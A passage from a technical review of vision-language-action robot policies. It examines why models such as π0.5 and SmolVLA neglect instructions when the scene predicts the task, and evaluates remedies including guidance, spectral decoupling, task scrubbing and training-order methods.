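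The learning-order example can be used to estimate how much goal influence such guidance needs. The scene supplied 0.8 of the output and the goal input 0.2, so guidance in a crossed test gives 0.8 − 0.2ω. This is negative, and so favours the instructed task, only when ω exceeds 4. More generally, the goal input's share has to exceed 1/(1 + ω). Zhang and colleagues report a recommended ω of 1.5 for π0.5, which requires a share above 40%. If this simple model is accurate, guidance at that strength mostly corrects trials in which the instruction already had considerable influence. A real robot replans many times per episode, so smaller shifts could also add up.

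But an instruction can affect the robot's actions without using the goal route. Amplifying the whole instruction's effect also amplifies the instruction shortcut. When Zhang and colleagues applied this guidance to π0.5 with moved objects, reaches to the soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been in training. π0's gains on LIBERO-CF are therefore weak evidence of a goal route.

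### Strengthening only the goal route

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, treats the two pathways differently. π0.5 turns random noise into a motion through a series of small steps, and at each step the network predicts a direction *v*. The method computes this direction again with each pathway masked and uses the differences:

v_ground = v − v(grounding masked)

v_direct = v − v(direct masked)

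v_new = v + 5 · v_ground − v_direct

The last line removes the direct effect and amplifies the grounding effect. The grounding mask is narrower than in the earlier experiment and blocks only the main camera's patches from reading the object names. The method uses no object coordinates and changes no weights.

When objects were moved in all ten LIBERO-Object tasks, π0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%, and completed the task in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. Its success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The team chose the weights on a set of development tasks, but π0.5 also reached the target more often in episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with that set (42.5%, up from 18.2%).

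Most of the gain remains when the grounding effect isn't amplified. In a separate set of 200 episodes, π0.5 reached the object 42 times without guidance and 75 times when the team only removed the direct effect. Also adding the grounding effect with a weight of 1 raised the count to 98, compared with 105 at the standard weight of 5. On the three development tasks, subtracting the grounding effect lowered reaches from 18 to 2 of 60.

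The results vary greatly between objects. Reaches to the milk rose from 0% to 92%, but reaches to the salad dressing, BBQ sauce and ketchup stayed at 0%, and those to the tomato sauce rose only to 2%. A network can therefore have a usable goal route for some objects and little or none for others. With the same method, π0 reached the moved object in 6 of 500 episodes and completed no task.

Performance improved less on new requests in familiar scenes, which are closer to the two-kitchen problem. Across three parts of LIBERO, reaches rose from 44.6% to 50.4% and success from 29.6% to 34.3%. On LIBERO-Object, reaches rose from 13.0% to 23.0%, but in six of the ten tasks the arm still never reached the requested object. The goal route may be missing for those requests, or present but too weak even after guidance.

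Distance also matters. For three LIBERO-Goal objects moved more than 30 cm, guidance raised the reach rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing the network's own grounding effect with an artificial push in the true direction raised it to 81%. The arm could therefore travel to many of these places, but the network's own signal was too weak to take it there. Task success was only 18% even with the artificial push, so reaching the object was not enough to complete the task.

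### Inherited ability or a route learned from robots?

π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma. In PaliGemma, an object's name draws attention to the object even after it moves. Zhang and colleagues found that the base version of π0.5, trained on varied robot data but not yet on LIBERO, still had this ability. The base versions of π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. All three then trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, and afterwards only π0.5 had it.

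This suggests that π0.5 learned most of its ability to find named objects before it trained on LIBERO. It must have learned to turn an object's location into a movement during robot training, because PaliGemma produces no robot actions. But that training includes the varied data used for the base model, so π0.5 may have learned its whole goal route before it trained on demonstrations in which each object had a fixed place.

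If so, π0.5 is evidence that redundant training doesn't necessarily erase an existing goal route, but not that it can create one. A weaker starvation view allows for this, because a pretrained goal route can keep its early advantage. π0 is more relevant to whether redundant training can create the route. It had little name grounding before or after LIBERO training, as expected under starvation. The result is also consistent with non-identifiability, since LIBERO never required π0 to distinguish an object's current position from its usual one.

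The comparison doesn't show what preserved the ability in π0.5. Its pretraining differs from π0's in several ways, including the block that stops action gradients from reaching the vision-language model. Testing the effect of that block would require two base models that differ only in whether they have it.

Fine-tuning can also make the goal less prominent without removing it. *Encoded but Not in Control* split the activity at the instruction's words into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation depended only on the scene or only on the requested object. After fine-tuning π0.5 on LIBERO, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object, in every layer analysed from the second onwards. The probes could still identify the object, although these measurements don't show which components guide the arm.

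An unused feature can also weaken, as the harder of two redundant features sometimes did in Hermann and Lampinen's image networks. A useful next test for robots would be to retrain only a policy's last layer on a few crossed demonstrations. In the cup-and-can example, the correct direction is the product of the request and the layout, which a linear last layer cannot compute from the two separately. If the retrained policy followed new requests in scenes it had not seen during retraining, the earlier layers must already have combined the words with the image. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the last layer might have had too few examples.

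### What to measure during training

The π0.5 results suggest that a policy can fail crossed tests and still have a goal route. They don't show whether a shortcut stopped that route from growing. Finding out would require measuring the strength of both the goal route and the shortcut during training.

The nearest existing measurement is the language share that Gerigk and colleagues tracked during training. But that share can fall because the scene's effect grows while the instruction's effect stays the same, so distinguishing starvation from overruling requires the absolute strength of the goal route. The pathway cuts could measure this if they were applied to copies of the policy saved at regular intervals during training. For each copy, the measurement would be how far the grounding pathway moves the planned motion towards the requested object in a fixed set of crossed scenes.

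Training the policy twice from the same initial weights could distinguish these cases, with one run on redundant demonstrations and the other on demonstrations where neither the scene nor an object's usual place reveals the target. If gradient starvation is strong, the grounding effect should grow in the second run but stall in the first once a shortcut removes most of the error. If the network learns the goal route but a shortcut overrules it, the grounding effect should grow at a similar rate in both runs, while the shortcut grows faster in the first. Measuring the gradient that reaches the grounding pathway would show whether any stall coincides with a loss of training signal.

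The initial weights matter as much as the data. Starting from π0.5's base model would mainly test whether an existing goal route survives. To test whether redundancy prevents a new route from forming, the experiment should start from a model like π0's base, in which an object's name no longer draws attention to the object.

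## Can goal dependence be restored without changing the data?

If the scene determines the goal in every demonstration, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the network should follow the scene or the instruction when the two conflict. Any method that restores the instruction's effect must therefore add an assumption about what to do when a scene is paired with an instruction it never had in the data.

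In the two-weight model, for example, the data require only that w_scene + w_goal = 1. If we add a penalty of 0.1 · w_scene² to the loss, the minimum moves to w_scene = 0 and w_goal = 1, and the model follows its instruction in a crossed test. The penalty works because we chose which input the model should rely on less. An equal penalty on both weights would have kept them equal. A real robot needs a more careful assumption about what to penalize, because the goal route also uses the image to find the cup.

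If a few demonstrations are crossed, the data determine the effect of the goal input, and a method may only need to help the network learn from those demonstrations.

### Penalising large scores

Spectral decoupling, the penalty that improved the results on coloured digits and blond men, is the most direct test of the gradient starvation view. *Gradient Starvation* replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's score *u*, so the loss for each example is

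log(1 + exp(−y · u)) + (μ/2) u²

With weight decay, the remaining error α on one example depended on the errors on all the others, through the matrix U S² Uᵀ. With the new penalty, that matrix cancels out, and each error changes on its own:

dα/dt = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/μ]

The matrix cancels because the new penalty depends only on the score. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises a weak feature more than a strong one, because the weak feature needs larger weights to produce the same score. With the new penalty, training a linearised network ends with the same score for every example. At μ = 0.01 this score is 3.36, which gives the correct action a probability of 97%.

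Suppose the linear model has a scene cue of size 2 and a goal input of size 1, and 1% of the examples are crossed. With weight decay of μ = 0.01, the model ends up giving the instructed action a probability of only 36% in the crossed examples. With spectral decoupling at the same μ, the probability is 97% in both crossed and ordinary examples. Training may take a long time to reach that point because the crossed examples contribute so little of the gradient.

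Without any crossed examples, scene and goal form a single feature, so the penalty doesn't change the balance between them and the scene still supplies 80% of the output. Spectral decoupling can therefore help a network use a few crossed demonstrations, but it can't replace them.

In the experiment with two crescents, the penalty did restore the curved boundary, even though a straight line already separated the classes. It could do so because the two features differed from point to point. Horizontal position alone gives points near the gap a lower score than distant ones, and the network can even out the scores by also using vertical position. If the wallpaper is equally clear in every image of a kitchen, the scores are already even, and also using the goal would not make them more even.

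The penalty adds the assumption that a network should spread its reliance over several features. This doesn't always help, and *Gradient Starvation* notes that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature remains reliable after training. The tests on digits and hair colour broke a familiar pairing, as a crossed test does, but neither task had a goal input. The penalty also applies most naturally to VLAs that choose among discrete action tokens, because it restrains scores that would otherwise keep growing. Flow matching has no such scores, since it already gives the network a finite target.

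### Making the scene cue unstable

Gerigk and colleagues designed task scrubbing on the assumption that the policy should not learn the task's identity from the image. The method adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the average of the visual features. The classifier trains normally, but its gradient changes sign before it reaches the visual part of the policy, so the classifier gets better at recognising the task while the visual part changes to make recognition harder. This training runs alongside the ordinary action loss, and a weight *w* sets the strength of the reversed gradient. For policies that freeze their visual encoder, such as SmolVLA, the team added a small trainable layer after the encoder.

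This does not remove task information from the image. During training, the accuracy of both the classifier and a separate probe that had no influence on the policy fell to chance or below, but linear probes trained afterwards could still identify the task. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the visual signal keeps changing, which makes the instruction a more dependable source.

The linear model shows how this could work. Suppose it has fitted the redundant data, with 0.8 of its output from the scene and 0.2 from the goal input. Flipping the sign of the scene feature changes the output to −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the error returns and both weights change again. By the time the model fits the new data, the goal input supplies 0.52 of the output. A second flip raises this to 0.71 and a third to 0.83. The scene feature identifies the task perfectly throughout, but the model has to relearn the scene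 weight after every flip, while what it has learned about the goal input remains useful.

Gerigk and colleagues ran proper crossed tests. The table gives their results, in percent, before and after scrubbing for the two LIBERO-Spatial tasks with the largest difference in viewpoint.

| Policy | Completes instructed task, crossed | Follows viewpoint, crossed | Success on familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
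| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 34 → 66 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For π0.5, scrubbing worked with two of the three seeds, and the third still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. In the task of placing a cube against a brown or white background, success in the crossed test rose from at most 5% to between 39% and 86%. But scrubbing sometimes reduced success on familiar pairings, from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM and from 97% to 57% for π0.5. On the real two-armed robot, with both cup colour and background as cues, SmolVLA-V1 went from never completing the instructed task to always completing it.

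These are the clearest gains from any method that leaves the demonstrations unchanged, but they have three weaknesses as evidence about goal dependence. First, each instruction goes with one bowl position or one side of the table, so a policy could pass the tests through an instruction shortcut, mapping the words to a memorised place without locating anything in the scene. A stricter test would also move the target.

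The tuning also used information that the training data lacked. Gerigk and colleagues chose *w* separately for each policy and task, partly based on success in the crossed test. The chosen values for LIBERO ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA. They acknowledge that choosing *w* from familiar pairings alone is an open problem. A laboratory with enough crossed episodes to tune *w* could also consider training on them.

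The third weakness is that the mechanism is unclear. SmolVLA gained the most in the crossed test, although it never followed the viewpoint before scrubbing. Scrubbing must have done something there other than remove that shortcut, such as making the policy less sensitive to unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Language share, which measures how far the words rather than the viewpoint move the action tokens, rose sharply during scrubbing. But a high share is not enough to stop a policy from following the viewpoint. In a comparison in the same paper, penalising attention from action tokens to the image raised the share above 90% in every policy tested, yet π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

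### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

To counter the collapse into a vision-only policy, *LangForce* compares two policies, one with the instruction and one without, and rewards the difference. For an observation *o*, a goal *g* and an action *a*, Bayes' rule gives

log [π(a | o, g) / p(a | o)] = log p(g | o, a) − log p(g | o)

The right-hand side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once we have seen the action. If people in a kitchen ask for the drawer and the cup equally often, a movement towards the cup raises the probability of "pick up the cup" from 0.5 to 1, a gain of one bit. In kitchen A, where the instruction is always "open the drawer", its probability is 1 before the arm moves, so the gain is zero. Averaged over the demonstrations, the quantity equals the conditional mutual information, and the information bound limits it as it does the ordinary loss.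 The objective gives no reward for following the instruction where the data are fully redundant.

*LangForce* estimates the two policies with one network. It adds 64 learnable tokens, called latent action queries, and passes only their final states to the part that generates motions. In this kind of language model, each token can draw only on tokens that come before it, so the order of the input controls what the queries contain:

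1. In the vision-only branch, the order is images, queries, instruction. The queries contain nothing from the instruction. They feed an action loss, whose gradient trains only the action part.
2. In the full branch, the order is images, instruction, queries. The queries can use both, and they feed the main action loss.
3. The language model also predicts the instruction in the vision-only branch, where it follows the queries. With *q* for the state of those queries, the ratio term is R = log p(g | o, q) − log p(g | o). The method blocks the gradient of the second part, so that the network can't raise R by getting worse at predicting the instruction from images alone.

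The total loss is 0.7 times the main action loss, plus 0.3 times the vision-only action loss, minus 0.1 times R. After training, the robot uses only the full branch.

The derivation requires the action that the demonstrator took, but the ratio term as written uses *q*, which comes from the images alone and so can't contain anything about the goal that the images lack. Because the second part of the term has no gradient, maximising R amounts to training the network to predict the instruction from the images and the queries. This is close to a control experiment in the same paper, which added a loss for predicting the instruction directly from the images. *LangForce* warns that such a loss can strengthen the vision shortcut.

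The ablations show how much each component contributes on SimplerEnv, where each version ran 480 trials per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy, also predicting the instruction from images | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 57.5% |
| Queries and both branches, no ratio term | 61.3% |
| Queries and ratio term, no vision-only action loss | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

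The full method raises success by 11.3 points, to 66.5%. That success rate appears in every table and matches the average of the four task scores, but the paper's introduction reports a gain of 8.8 points and its discussion of the ablations reports 63.5% success. Without the ratio term, the method still achieves slightly more than half of the 11.3-point gain. Raising the term's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered success to 61.6%, so the benefit depends on tuning.

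SimplerEnv measures general success and is not a crossed test, so a policy can score higher by recognising or gripping objects better. The improvement was 25 points for putting an eggplant in a basket but only about 2 for putting a spoon on a towel. *LangForce* doesn't report whether the failures involved the wrong object.

The tests on a real arm come closer to measuring the choice of target, because several coloured blocks lay on the table during training. With a red block, whose colour did not appear in the robot demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary policy in 2. With four kinds of vegetable, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary policy in 71. But the scene did not determine the goal in these demonstrations, so the tests don't show what the method does with data in which the instruction is redundant.

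*LangForce* also reports that, on LIBERO-Goal, its network was worse than the ordinary one at predicting the instruction from the images, with a loss of 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The paper interprets this as a sign that the ordinary network is overconfident about the task. But LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions, and guessing evenly among them would give a loss of just 2.3 nats for a whole sentence. Both networks do far worse than that, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether either one infers the goal from the scene.

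Xu and colleagues independently tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO and got more mixed results. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, LangForce succeeded in 10% to 48% of trials, depending on the part of the benchmark, far more often than π0.5. But LangForce did worse than π0.5 when objects swapped positions and the instruction stayed the same: 11% against 20% on Spatial, 10% against 17% on Object and 4% against 38% on Goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it neglects the visual cues it needs for a new layout. A stronger instruction shortcut would also fail when objects move, so distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of where the gripper closed.

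### Building the goal into the structure

Another approach is to change how the goal input enters the network. In one design, a hypernetwork takes the goal as input and outputs the weights of the policy network, which receives only the observation.

The earlier example with a cup and a can shows why this might help. The correct direction was a = g · p, where *p* is the layout. An ordinary network has to learn this product. A hypernetwork can output *g* as a weight, which the policy then multiplies by *p*, so the multiplication is built into the architecture. When layouts vary, the scene route is c · p, and the generated policy still has to learn that product. The design therefore adds the assumption that the goal should change how the policy responds to the scene.

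A hypernetwork doesn't force the policy to use the goal. It can output the same weights for every instruction, and if each kitchen has one fixed layout, a policy that looks up the action from the wallpaper would still fit all the data. The hypernetwork could also output weights that produce one memorised motion per instruction. If the simplicity view is right, hypernetworks should improve results on crossed tests mainly when layouts vary. Comparing fixed and varied layouts, with an ordinary network of similar size as a control, would test this.

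*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* separates the two inputs differently. Xu and colleagues factorise the policy as

π(a | o, g) ∝ p(a | o) · L(g | o, a)

The first factor, the prior, gives actions that are possible in the scene. The second, the likelihood, scores how well each action matches the instruction. For picking up objects, the prior is AnyGrasp, an existing model that generates many possible grips for the objects in view. A second network then uses the instruction to choose among them. For movements after contact, a motion generator is first trained on images, and language is added afterwards.

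The prior needs to be broad. Suppose we learn it from kitchen A's demonstrations, and it gives the drawer a probability of 0.999 and the cup 0.001. Even if the likelihood favours the cup by 100 to 1, the robot picks up the cup only 9% of the time. With a general model that proposes both equally often, the same likelihood raises this to 99%. The factorisation helps because the grasp model learned from other data that cups are things to pick up, wherever they are.

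The likelihood also receives the image, so it could still learn a shortcut, such as giving drawer handles high scores in kitchen A. Xu and colleagues report better generalisation than existing methods to unseen instructions, objects and environments. Part of this gain could come from a wider choice of grips, so a crossed test with the same grasp model in both policies would be more informative.

### Images first, or instructions first

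In *APT*, Xu and colleagues keep the idea of a prior but drop the separate scoring step. They first train only half the layers of the action part, without language. They then insert a new layer after each existing one, add the instruction as an input, and train all the layers together. Adjustable gates control how strongly features from the vision-language model enter each layer. They also assume that language should refine existing motor skills.

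Their ablation shows that cleaner gradients to the vision-language model can't fully explain the benefit. When they blocked these gradients in both policies, training on images first still raised success from 58% to 74% with new objects and from 40% to 90% with new containers. This gain must therefore have come through the action part. Some of it may be better motor control, because the first stage alone lasts 100,000 steps.

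On LIBERO-PRO, the best version of APT beat LangForce in seven of eight comparisons. When objects swapped places, APT succeeded in 62% of trials on Spatial and in 10% to 24% on the other parts. The tests that name new objects in familiar scenes are close to crossed tests. The policies had trained on the usual LIBERO demonstrations, but APT had also trained on four large robot datasets. Without those datasets, it kept some of its advantage in the separate pick-and-place benchmark but did considerably worse with new objects, so part of its success comes from the additional data.

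In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) do almost the opposite and train the policy on language and motion before it uses images. They first tested a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". The policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases with its usual image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. The last result is below the 50% expected by chance, so the image could make the policy predict motion that contradicted the instruction.

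To make the words more informative, Lin and colleagues cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into short segments. A vision-language model proposed the cuts and described each movement, and people checked the results, leaving 33,116 segments. The researchers first trained the policy to predict each motion from its description and the robot's joint state, without images. They then trained it as usual on complete tasks, with images.

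This method records no new robot data, but it does change the labels. "Open the drawer" becomes a series of descriptions of individual movements, which the scene determines less completely. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by pretraining another policy on the same segments and descriptions with the images included. Success rates were, in percent:

| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | LIBERO | Three real tasks |
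|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| Descriptions and images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
| Descriptions only | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |

The new labels thus account for much of the gain in simulation, but hiding the images made the larger difference on the real robot. The real tasks were to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places or put a drink in one of nine cells. The starting scene was the same for every target, so the robot needed the instruction to succeed, but this also means the tasks were not a crossed test of redundant training. Each policy had only 20 trials per real task.

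After pretraining on descriptions alone, the policy moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases when tested without images. This fell only to 95% when Lin and colleagues gave it the joint positions from an opposite movement. They tested only the ordinary policy with conflicting images, so the results don't show whether the new policy would still follow the words when it also receives images. The method also assumes that words can specify a motion without reference to the scene. That is true of "move upward", but for "pick up the cup" the method would produce an instruction shortcut, because the right motion depends on where the cup is.

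The results from the two training orders are hard to reconcile with the view that the input learned first always dominates. On that view, APT should produce policies that ignore their instructions and LA4VLA should produce policies that neglect the image, but both methods improved results in tests that need both inputs. In both methods, the action part learns general motor skills from varied robot data before it adapts to a narrow set of tasks. Gerigk and colleagues' comparison of SmolVLA with and without action pretraining also suggests that this early training matters. It may reduce the need for a quick visual shortcut because the action part can already move competently, or it may form part of a goal route.

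If one training method does better than another with the same final demonstrations, the difference supports the views that attribute the problem to the learner, because the data view alone can't explain it. But the difference doesn't show which of those views is right. Scrubbing, for example, could slow the learning of the scene route, in which case that route should form later. It could restore errors that train the goal route, in which case more gradient should reach that route. Or it could weaken a shortcut that had been overriding a goal route from pretraining, in which case the goal route should be equally strong with and without scrubbing.
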